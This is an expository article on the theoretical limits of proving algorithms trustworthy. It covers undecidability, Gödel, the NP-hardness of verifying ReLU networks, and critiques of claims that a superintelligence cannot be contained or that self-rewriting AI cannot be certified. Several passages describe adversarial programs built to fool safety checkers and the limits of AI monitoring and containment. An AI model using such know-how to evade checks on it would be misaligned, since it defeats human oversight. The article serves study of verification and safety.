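# Fundamental limits on provably trustworthy algorithms and what they imply for deployment

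## What it means to prove an algorithm trustworthy

In the narrow sense used in computer science, an algorithm is provably trustworthy when someone has proved that it meets its *specification*, an exact statement of what it must or must not do. A *guarantee* is a proved statement that a system meets a specification under listed assumptions. Formal verification, the discipline that produces guarantees, is about as old as the programmable computer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces it to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Turing proved a small fact about each instruction and combined these facts into a proof about the whole program. Proofs of programs still follow that pattern, and chip designers routinely use automated versions of it.

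Mathematicians have also proved that some guarantees are impossible or impractical to obtain. No procedure can judge every program correctly, exact checks of neural networks can take exponential time, and common fairness criteria conflict with one another. These results matter for deployment because a regulator or buyer may ask for a proof that nobody could supply, and a developer may cite a theorem as an excuse for withholding a proof that is feasible. Distinguishing these cases requires defining some terms.

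### A proof and a test record

TimSort is a program that sorts lists. Tim Peters wrote it for the programming language Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it as their default. De Gouw and de Boer, two computer scientists in Amsterdam, estimate that it runs on billions of machines. Few programs have a longer record of working. In 2013, their group tried to prove TimSort correct and failed because the program had a bug.

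TimSort scans a list for stretches that are already in order, records their lengths in a table, and merges them. To save memory, it reserves only a short table. This is enough if each length exceeds the sum of the next two, because the lengths then grow so fast from the last entry to the first that a small number of entries covers even a huge list. After each new entry, TimSort checked this rule on the last three lengths and merged stretches where it failed. Suppose the table holds 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a stretch of 30 arrives. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the 25 and the 20, leaving 120, 80, 45 and 30. The last three lengths now satisfy the rule, since 80 exceeds 45 + 30, so the checking stops. But the first three break it, since 120 is less than 80 + 45. If enough of these violations accumulate, the table overflows and the program crashes.

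Ordinary tests were unlikely to trigger the error. The smallest list that does so has 67,108,864 items, according to dj3500, a user of the programming-contest site Codeforces, and the items must be in an unusual order. The researchers' institute, CWI, reported that an earlier fix for the error was wrong. The researchers' own fix checks the last four lengths. They used a verification tool called KeY to prove that the fixed version keeps the rule for every possible input. The proof took more than two million inferences and thousands of manual steps.

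Testing every input could not have replaced that effort, because ten 32-bit numbers can form 2³²⁰ different lists, roughly a 2 followed by 96 zeros. Unlike a test record, a proof also covers the inputs that nobody tried, as long as the other parts of the guarantee hold.

### The four parts of a guarantee

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The verifier returns yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, usually with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) writes this as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that system M satisfies property P in environment E. A guarantee therefore has four parts, the three inputs and the proof, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate it.

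A usable specification for a sorting program must require that the output is in ascending order and that it contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The first requirement is obvious, but without the second, a program that discards its input and returns an empty list would meet the specification.

Errors in the model of the system can be harder to notice. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes one in a binary search, a method that finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part still to search. Jon Bentley had proved the program correct in a well-known textbook, and had also tested it. The program finds the middle of the list by adding the positions of the two ends and dividing by two. Bentley's proof assumed integers of unlimited size, for which this works, but Java's standard integers stop at 2³¹ − 1. A larger sum wraps round to a negative number,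 so the search crashes on lists of about a billion items or more. Bloch had written the same line into Java's own library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke a user's program.

Assumptions about the environment state the conditions under which the guarantee applies. One simple assumption in the TimSort proof is that the merging routine runs only after the program has recorded at least one stretch. Such assumptions are far harder to write for AI systems. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contrasts ordinary software, whose correctness is defined relative to a fixed and known machine, with robots, which act in surroundings their designers only partly know. Seshia's group gives the example of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. A model that allows for anything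 other road users might conceivably do produces so many false alarms that the verification becomes useless.

Only the remaining part, the proof, can be checked in full by a machine. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a proof checker is a small, verified program that rejects any invalid step, so it does not matter whether a person or an unreliable AI model wrote the proof. The other three parts have no comparable check, so somebody has to judge whether the model resembles the machine, whether the assumptions fit the place of use, and whether the specification captures what people wanted.

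A guarantee can also be probabilistic. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which are similar to the parts above. The paper's definition allows either a proof that harm never occurs or a proved upper bound on its probability. The bound still holds only relative to the world model.

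### Sound, complete and tractable

A *verifier* is a procedure that takes a system and a specification and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is *sound* if it never returns "holds" when the system violates the specification. It is *complete* if it returns "holds" whenever the system satisfies the specification. It is *tractable* if its running time grows at most polynomially with the problem size n. At n = 100, the polynomial n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

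A verifier with only one or two of these properties can still be useless. One that always answers "holds" is complete and very fast, but it approves every faulty system. One that always answers "unknown" is sound and equally fast, but it provides no information. If a program always stops and has finitely many possible inputs, a verifier can be sound and complete by running the program on every input and comparing the results with the specification, but for the ten-number lists above it would not finish within the lifetime of the universe. It is hard to get all three properties together, or to give up a little of one for a lot of the others.

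In *Soundness and Completeness*, Meyer says he would rather give up completeness than soundness, since a false alarm does less damage than a missed error. But he notes that programmers abandon a tool that buries useful warnings under irrelevant ones, so in practice a sound verifier must also come close to completeness. The neural-network verifiers that Liu, Strong and colleagues survey in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) are likewise all sound, and some accept incompleteness in exchange for speed.

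Definitions of "sound" and "complete" vary across the literature. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines them much as above, whereas Liu's group calls a verifier complete only if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Writers on bug-finding tools often call an analysis sound if it reports all errors, which is the same idea stated in terms of errors.

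For some problems, such as making a timetable without clashes, a proposed solution is quick to check even where finding one seems to take a long search. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. No polynomial-time method is known for any NP-hard problem, and a method for one would yield methods for all the quickly checkable problems. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, dates the question to 1971 and reports that most researchers expect the answer to be no. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described it as unsolved at the end of November 2026. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so particular instances of an NP-hard problem can be easy.

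### Systems that learn from data

Many of the limits concern neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. In a *ReLU network* that function is max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Albarghouthi's smallest example computes max(0, 2x + 1), so an input of 3 gives 7 and an input of −2 gives 0. A *classifier* assigns its input to one of several classes. A network does this by computing one number per class and choosing the class with the largest number. The typical claim to verify is that for every input in a set X, the output lies in a set Y.

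Because training sets a model's weights from examples, a guarantee about the model has to include assumptions about the data. A *data distribution* assigns probabilities to possible inputs, such as road camera images of rain or of a child on a bicycle. Nobody expects a classifier to work for every distribution, so Wing replaces the environment with the data and writes D, M ⊨ P. She sees a risk of circularity, because the assumptions needed to describe unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model. She proposes either checking the description of D separately with statistical tools or starting with a description simple enough for a person to inspect.

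### Reading an impossibility theorem

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method can achieve X if certain premises hold. Any method that achieves X must therefore break at least one of those premises, so the useful question about a deployed system is which one it breaks.

Whether a program will eventually stop is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in finite time for every program in a realistic language. An algorithm can still be right about a given program, and existing tools give sound answers for very large classes of programs, especially when programmers supply hints. The theorem doesn't rule out these tools because they don't try to handle every program. Meyer complains that programmers still object that a termination checker is impossible when they hear of one.

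The "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning are another case. They state that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Real problems have structure, so this premise is false almost everywhere that people use machine learning. The theorems therefore don't rule out a guarantee for a particular algorithm, but that guarantee still needs its own proof.

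NP-hardness results depend on a different kind of premise, because they rule out a fast general method only if P and NP differ. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from Hong Kong, Guo (2026) proposes reading impossibility results as design rules. Under this proposal, each result should come with a boundary that engineers can compute in advance, a measured penalty for crossing it, and a remedy for those who must cross it. This is a good standard, but a demanding one. For example, the undecidability of termination doesn't provide a program size below which designers are safe.

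### Five kinds of limit

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than forty results and conjectures and sorts them by the mechanism that produces each limit.

| Kind | Where the limit comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A formal system faces more questions than its rules can settle, often including questions about itself | Rice's theorem, on judging programs |
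| Indistinguishability | Different inner workings produce the same observations, so more data does not separate them | Inferring a person's preferences from behaviour alone |
| Induction | Finite experience fits many models that disagree about new cases | The "no free lunch" theorems |
| Trade-offs | Several desirable criteria cannot all reach their best value together | Arrow's theorem on voting; the fairness theorems |
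| Intractability | A method exists in principle but needs more time or memory than anyone has | Learning tasks that need exponentially large networks |

Different kinds of limits call for different responses. More computing power can help with intractability, up to a point, but it doesn't help with a trade-off. Extra assumptions can distinguish between explanations when data alone cannot.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also found that some of the theorems are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. One theorem is that no explanation of certain AI decisions can be both fully accurate and comprehensible, but it treats an explanation as a mathematical proof, which is not what most people asking for one have in mind. Another, Yampolskiy's own, is that humans cannot safely control a superior intelligence, but the kind of control it rules out is literal obedience to every command,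 including commands that refer to themselves. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that the same proof would apply to controlling another human or oneself, which strongly suggests that the theorem concerns something stricter than what people ordinarily call control. Several other entries are labeled "not proven" in the survey's table, including Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it).

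The survey concludes that proofs of 100% safety can never exist, while probabilistic guarantees are attainable. It gives two reasons: deductive systems have limits, and nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. The first reason does not support this conclusion for an individual system. The repaired TimSort has a proof that holds without exception, relative to its model, and no theorem about all programs rules out such a proof. The second reason is stronger, but it also applies to probabilistic guarantees, since a probability of failure depends on assumptions about the world too.

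### Proved properties and everyday trust

When people call a system trustworthy, they usually mean more than that it meets a specification. Wing lists reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI she adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and ethics, and leaves the list open. Some of these properties have exact definitions. Fairness has several, and some of them conflict. Other properties, such as transparency, have no exact definition yet and may never get one. Wing concludes that "verification of AI systems will be limited to what can be formalized".

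Even ordinary tasks can be hard to specify formally. Albarghouthi notes that nobody can mathematically define recognising a cat in a picture, and that engineers use learning for such tasks because they cannot write the definition down. They can often specify a narrower property, such as that a tiny change to the picture leaves the answer unchanged, but a classifier with that property could still be wrong about cats. Seshia's group suggests specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the learned component. For example, recognising pedestrians has no formal definition, but it is straightforward to state that a car must keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. Harm is harder to specify in general. Dalrymple's group cites theoretical definitions of harm and causation but concedes that neither is easy to formalise. They suggest that engineers can sometimes define harm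 for one particular context, and they consider using several specifications at once because any single one may be inadequate.

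## Why no procedure can judge every program

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm, D, existed, it would take the text of a program and an input, always finish, and correctly answer "stops" or "runs forever". We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If D answers "stops", G loops forever, and if D answers "runs forever", G stops. When G runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what D answers. This contradicts the assumption that D is always correct, so D cannot exist.

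This is the *halting problem*, and half of it is solvable. If a program stops, running it will eventually confirm that. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops. If one existed, we could run it alongside the program itself and wait for either to finish, which would give us D.

### From stopping to behaviour

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result from stopping to almost every property of what a program computes. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, such as sorting every list correctly, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The proof assumes that a program that never answers lacks the property (otherwise the same argument works with the roles swapped) and uses a program Q that has it. For any program M and input w, one can build a new program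 that first runs M on w, discards the result, and then behaves like Q. The new program has the property if M stops on w; otherwise it never answers and lacks the property. An algorithm that could decide the property for every program would therefore solve the halting problem.

Safety rules often restrict actions rather than outputs, but the same argument applies. Suppose the rule forbids opening a vault, and a program runs M on w, sealed off from the outside world, then opens the vault if M halts. This program breaks the rule exactly when M halts on w, so a procedure that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would again solve the halting problem.

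The puzzle can be a famous one, such as Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle (2026) uses it in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. His program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden action if it finds a number that is not such a sum. The program is short and easy to read, and it is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, which was still an open question in November 2026. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so no feasible test will catch the program if it is unsafe. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps and it passed every time. A control program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001.

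A small change to the puzzle can make the program provable. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker relative of the conjecture, as the Chinese outlet 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reported. The weaker statement is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three). A program that opens the vault when it finds an exception to this statement is now provably safe.

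### What watching can confirm

Seeing the vault open proves a violation, but seeing it stay shut for a thousand steps doesn't prove that it will stay shut on the next. Pérez-Acle formalizes this asymmetry by considering a gatekeeper who must support every verdict with a *certificate*, which is finite evidence that a program can check in finite time. The number of the step at which the vault opens is enough to certify a violation, since anyone can rerun the program that far. But no checkable set of rules supplies certificates for all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. If one did, we could eventually identify every puzzle that has no solution by searching through the certificates, and every puzzle that has one by running it. Doing both at once would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

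Certificates are more limited for two other common rules. Confidentiality requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds, and responsiveness requires it to answer every request eventually. For both rules, certificates can cover neither all the compliant programs nor all the violating ones. For each "no" in the table, there is a program that belongs in that column exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

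| Rule | Can certificates confirm every violation? | Can they confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the vault | Yes, by running the program until the vault opens | No: "Solve the puzzle, then open the vault" |
| Publish the same report for either secret | No: "If the secret is 0, publish 0. If it is 1, solve the puzzle, then publish 0" | No: "Solve the puzzle, then publish the secret" |
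| Answer every request eventually | No: "Solve the puzzle, then answer" | No: "On request number n, work on the puzzle for n steps. If it is still unsolved, answer; otherwise hang" |

The confidentiality row assumes an observer who can see what the program publishes but not when it does so, and who cannot tell whether the program has stopped or is just slow.

A general theorem underlies all three rows. Certificates can confirm that a program follows a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record of events can permanently establish compliance. "Publishes a signed statement before doing anything else" meets this condition, but rules that something "never" or "always eventually" happens do not. Rule writers can sometimes work around this by requiring a visible act instead of an absence, although a program that signs a statement and then opens the vault would still comply.

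Adding more sound rules still leaves some safe programs uncertified. For any sound set of rules, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the vault if it finds one. Sound rules cannot certify this program, so it searches forever and never opens the vault. The program needs little code beyond the certificate checker. Pérez-Acle built it for four small checkers of 64 to 409 characters, adding fewer than 950 characters each time.

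### What a time limit changes

If only the first T steps of a run matter, a gatekeeper can check whether a program obeys the vault rule by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle's time-budget theorem shows that reading the code instead cannot be much faster in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of the verdict, opening the vault after "permitted" and doing nothing after "forbidden". If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within T steps, its verdict is wrong. On a machine that can simulate programs efficiently, a checker that is always right therefore needs on the order of T steps for some program whose text has only about log T bits.

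In one experiment, eight checkers judged programs built to defeat them, with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the whole budget was always right. The seven faster ones were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the budget.

Programs that nobody designed to defeat a checker are far easier to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and these typically performed the forbidden action within the first six steps. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two programs and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. He concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. That seems right for these programs,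 but he excluded those whose true status he could not establish, and late violations would be hardest to find among them. Random programs also don't resemble the software people write or the code an attacker would write.

Longer tests did not remove the errors for confidentiality. At 64 steps and beyond, the test still rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the errors at 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that every one came from a program that published the same endless sequence at a different speed for each secret. Wherever the test stopped, the program had published more of the sequence for one secret than for the other.

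### The argument applied to advanced AI

The vault construction comes from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), in which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues revised an argument from their 2016 preprint. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than the best human minds. Their program runs an arbitrary computation and, if that finishes, executes a routine that harms humans. Whether an arbitrary program will cause harm is therefore undecidable. They define containment as a strategy that blocks a machine whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise, and conclude that containment is impossible.

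Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result from arbitrary programs to one superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine can simulate any program and that its language includes a harmful operation. These assumptions are not enough, because a machine could simulate every possible program in a sealed memory and never connect the results to the harmful operation. Such a machine is harmless on every input, and its designer could prove it. The conclusion follows only if the machine will carry out "solve this puzzle, then do harm" when its input calls for it, which is a design fault rather than a consequence of being powerful. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied after the paper attracted press attention. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) makes the narrower point that the argument does not preclude practical work on the safety of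 future systems.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, also considers systems that rewrite themselves. He models rewriting as a computable step that turns each program into its successor. If the step turns some safe programs into unsafe ones and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the step preserves its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its status after the next rewrite". He also argues that supervision by a second AI does not help, because a supervisor able to represent everything the first system does is subject to the same theorem.

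The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita draws too much from it when he says that a system's safety can be certified to persist only if the system has stopped changing what it computes. Consider a rewriting step that adds one to every answer a program gives, and a rule that a program must always answer and must never answer 1. The step would make a program that always answers 0 break the rule, so the theorem applies to this step. Yet if the step is applied repeatedly to a program that always answers 2, the program will always answer 3, then 4, and keep changing without ever breaking the rule, which can be proved in one line. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every starting program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the rewriting step can avoid the theorem, and that whether a given system ever fails is an empirical question.

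All these results share four premises, and a deployed system may fail to meet any of them.

### Unlimited time and memory

No physical computer has unlimited memory. A language model has a fixed number of weights, stored at finite precision, and a maximum context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Producing an answer of limited length is therefore a finite computation on one of finitely many inputs, so every question about it is decidable in principle. But a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces and a context of only 1,000 of them allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Some methods avoid trying every input, but exact checking of neural networks is NP-hard.

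Ordinary programs with limited memory are in a similar position. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it has not opened the vault after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will never open it. At 300 bits, that is already about 10⁹⁰ steps. Pérez-Acle sums this up as "finite does not mean feasible", but his exponential time bound is for checkers that must predict the first 2ᵐ steps of any program, including programs that use more than m bits. For programs that stay within m bits, he proves only that an always-correct checker needs roughly m bits of memory. How much time it needs is an open question. The problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for all of those.

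In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that Rice's theorem makes the alignment of an arbitrary model undecidable. They propose building systems from a finite set of operations already proved aligned, and requiring every system to reach a final state in finite time. The halting requirement does not resolve undecidability by itself, although the paper's title suggests it does. Pérez-Acle describes a program that, on input n, runs some computation for n steps and returns 1 if it has finished and 0 if it has not. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it always returns 0 is as hard as the halting problem. Requiring a program to halt makes such questions decidable only if the number of possible inputs is also finite, and then only in principle.

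The other half of the proposal, building programs from parts proved safe, contributes more, but it still needs a proof that the parts combine safely. For example, reading a secret and publishing a number can each be harmless alone but leak the secret when done in that order.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that even for finite machines, no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite configurations. This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. But an operator usually needs a guarantee for only one configuration or a short list, and Gumbau Mezquita agrees that an algorithm can decide those cases, though the computation is sometimes infeasible.

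### Every possible program

The theorems apply to a procedure that must judge any program it is given. Engineers who write their own software don't need such a procedure, because they can limit themselves to programs they can prove correct. They have no reason, for example, to write a program whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture. The repaired TimSort came about this way, and engineers have since verified much larger software.

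Even when it seems impossible to tell whether a program will stop, a proof may turn up. Mathematicians have long known how to write a program that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the primes, is false. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The computer-checkable version runs to nearly 17.4 million lines, according to IANS (2026). There is now a proof that this program never stops, although the halting problem remains undecidable.

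This reply is weaker for systems that learn. Training sets a network's weights, so the developer has to judge a program that nobody wrote. The network still belongs to a restricted class, because its architecture is known. The premise is closest to true when an AI agent writes and runs new programs during use, because the gatekeeper must then judge code whose author may be careless or hostile. Requiring a proof with every program moves the work to the author, but it also means rejecting safe programs that arrive without one.

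### A property of behaviour

Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. Anyone can read a program and check whether it contains an instruction that opens the vault. A program without one is safe if the vault has no other way to open. The check also rejects safe programs that contain the instruction but never reach it.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, uses the same distinction against Alfonseca's group, which had also invoked Rice's theorem. Fox describes a program that writes a secret into its memory, erases it, and then gives a harmless answer. Its outputs match those of a clean program, but anyone watching its memory learns the secret. Containment in this sense depends on how a machine computes as well as on what it computes, so its undecidability does not follow from Rice's theorem. Fox suspects that containment is undecidable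 anyway. His objection does not affect the group's main proof, which reduces the halting problem directly to deciding harm, without using Rice's theorem.

### A verdict that is always right

None of these theorems rules out a verifier that may answer "unknown". Alfonseca's group defines containment so that the gatekeeper must allow every harmless action, which few operators would insist on. Pérez-Acle instead requires only a checkable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and no forbidden program. Such lists often exist. For example, if the only programs it must admit are those that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognize them by reading their code.

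The number of good programs rejected depends on the rule being enforced and the effort put into checking. Pérez-Acle measured it on complete sets of tiny machines with three to five states. A check that admitted only machines with no forbidden operation accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a check that admitted only machines that publish nothing accepted 35.3% at three states and 10.9% at five. More careful methods did better when run on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in his test language. They certified 98.2% as safe, and they certified confidentiality for 42.6% of the programs whose status he could establish, with no errors.

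No checker can judge every program, even if its verdicts only have to be probably right. If a checker that flips coins were right with probability at least two-thirds on *every* program, one could compute its probabilities step by step and build a checker that is always right, which is impossible. A checker can be right about *most* programs, as the random-program tests show, but its record is little evidence of how it would judge a program written to fool it.

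### What Gödel's theorem adds

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms an algorithm can list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. So whichever sound proof system engineers fix in advance, some safe program has no proof of safety in it. This is another case of the asymmetry of confirmation, with proofs as the certificates. Which safe programs lack a proof depends on the axioms. For example, a program might search the fixed system for a proof of its own safety and open the vault if it finds one. The system cannot prove this program safe, but anyone who also accepts that the system proves only truths can conclude that the program never opens the vault. Adding that assumption as an axiom makes a safety proof possible, which more computing power could not do.

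Some writers draw much stronger conclusions from the theorem. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a verifier working in a fixed system must either miss some safe systems or issue false certificates. This is true of a verifier that must judge every program, but it doesn't identify any actual system whose safety can't be proved. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) go further in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, arguing from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably. The theorems do not support that conclusion. The programming language Python can express every computation, so questions about Python programs in general are undecidable, but a Python program that prints one word and stops is predictable. A trained model is also not a formal system in Gödel's sense, because it has no axioms and nothing forces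 its answers to be consistent. Whether its behaviour is predictable depends on the model and the question being asked about it.

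## How hard it is to verify a neural network

Verifying a single ReLU network f means checking whether its output f(x) meets a given condition for every input x in a set X. Usually X is a box, which gives each input number a lower and an upper limit, and the condition is a list of linear inequalities. The problem is decidable, so the obstacle to an exact answer is computing time.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. From two inputs a and b, three ReLU units compute

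h₁ = max(0, 0.33a + 0.2b), h₂ = max(0, −0.1a + 1.13b), h₃ = max(0, 1.03a − 1.03b),

and the output is 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07. The network seems to return roughly the larger of its inputs, since (3, 2) gives 3.049 and (4, 9) gives 9.026. Suppose the specification is that for all inputs between 0 and 10, the output lies within 0.1 of the larger input. Both tests pass, but the specification is false, because (10, 0) gives 10.853. The violations fill a sliver of about 4% of the input square, where b is so small compared with a that h₂ is zero. A verifier has to find such a sliver or prove that none exists. With three units this is easy, since there are at most eight combinations of zero and non-zero units to examine.

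### A logical formula inside a network

For larger networks, finding an exact answer can be as hard as solving 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle. A 3SAT formula has n variables that can be true or false, and m clauses such as "A or B or not C", each joining three variables or their negations. The task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. 3SAT is NP-hard, and Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, show how to turn any 3SAT formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output.

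Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). To rule out values in between, two units for each input x compute max(0, ½ − x) and max(0, x − ½). Their sum is the distance from x to ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. Each clause gets one unit that detects when the clause is false. For "A or B or not C", the unit computes max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)). This is 1 when A and B are false and C is true, the only assignment that makes the clause false, and 0 for every other true-or-false assignment.

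The output is the sum of the distances minus the sum of the clause units. The distances add up to at most n/2, and the clause units can only reduce the total. The output therefore equals n/2 if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true, and is smaller otherwise. With three variables and the single clause above, the inputs (1, 0, 1) give 1.5, while (0, 0, 1) makes the clause false and gives 0.5.

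Now ask a verifier whether the output stays below n/2 for all inputs between 0 and 1. "Violated" means that the formula has a solution, and "holds" means that it has none. The network needs only 2n + m hidden units, so a fast exact verifier would also be a fast 3SAT solver. Unless P = NP, no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on every ReLU network. (Strictly, theorists call the verification problem coNP-hard, because short evidence exists for violations and not, as far as anyone knows, for every guarantee.)

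### Repairs and stronger versions

Guy Katz and colleagues published the first proof for ReLU networks in 2017, together with a verifier called Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange found two gaps in the proof. One comes from the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1), which Katz's group used in place of the distance to ½, with ε a small number. They required a result between 0 and ε, intending to force x close to 0 or 1. But if ε is 0.1, an input of 0.5 gives exactly 0 and passes, so the network could meet the output condition with inputs that correspond to no assignment. The distance units close this gap. Katz's group also repaired it, slightly differently, in an extended version of their paper.

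The other gap concerned the claim that violations are quick to check. The obvious evidence is an input that violates the specification, but Katz's group gave no limit on how many digits that input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLU units are on (passing their value along) and which are off (returning zero). Once this pattern is fixed, the network reduces to a system of linear inequalities, which known algorithms can solve in polynomial time. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they later derived the missing limit on digits from the same argument. The argument also implies that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound.

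Sälzer and Lange proved that the verification problem stays NP-hard even if every weight and constant in the network is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

Verification is also hard in the worst case when the input region is small. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) starts from an NP-hard question about graphs whose edges have positive or negative weights, which is whether the nodes can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a total weight above zero. The paper's network has one input per node and adds up weight × |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. Setting one group's inputs to 1 and the other's to 0 makes the output equal to the total weight between the groups. Halving all the inputs halves the output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily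 close to the origin. Adding constants to the units shifts this behavior from the origin to any other point. Verification is therefore hard for every input region that contains a ball, however small, and for every fixed output threshold.

Froese and colleagues' advance is to show that verifying a network with one hidden layer and one output is hard regardless of the choice of input region. They also describe hardness for such networks as an open question that they settle, but Sälzer and Lange's earlier construction already had one hidden layer and one output. The advance matters for deployment because the most common specification, that a small change to a picture leaves the answer unchanged, covers only a small region of inputs.

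Verification is easier when a network has few inputs. For networks of this last form, with m hidden units and d inputs, Froese and colleagues show that an exact method needs to examine at most 2m^(d−1) directions in the input space, or 2^(m+1) if that is smaller. With 300 hidden units, the limit is about 16 billion for 5 inputs and about 10⁹⁰ for thousands of inputs.

### Bounds and splitting

Practical verifiers try to avoid examining every case by computing *bounds*, limits that the output cannot exceed. Take f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x) for x between 0 and 1. Neither x + 1 nor x is negative in this range, so f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1 for every x.

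The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, computes a range for each unit in turn. The first unit lies in [1, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so their difference lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but much too wide. Its lower end combines the first unit's value at x = 0 with the second unit's value at x = 1, and x cannot be both. If the specification is that f is at least 0.5, a verifier that uses only these intervals has to return "unknown".

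*Branch-and-bound* splits the problem and computes new bounds for each piece. For x in [0, 0.5], the first unit lies in [1, 1.5] and the second in [0, 0.5], so f lies in [0.5, 1.5]. For x in [0.5, 1], the ranges are [1.5, 2] and [0.5, 1], so f again lies in [0.5, 1.5]. Together, these bounds prove the specification.

In general, the verifier keeps a list of pieces. It deletes each piece it can prove safe and splits the others, while also searching for a counterexample. It returns "holds" when the list is empty, "violated" when it finds a counterexample, and "unknown" when time runs out. This procedure is sound if the bounds are valid.

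The number of pieces depends on how tight the bounds are. In the example, a piece of width w gives a lower bound of 1 − w. Proving that f is at least 0.9 therefore takes ten pieces, and proving that it is at least 0.99 takes a hundred. Although f is at least 1, no finite number of pieces proves it.

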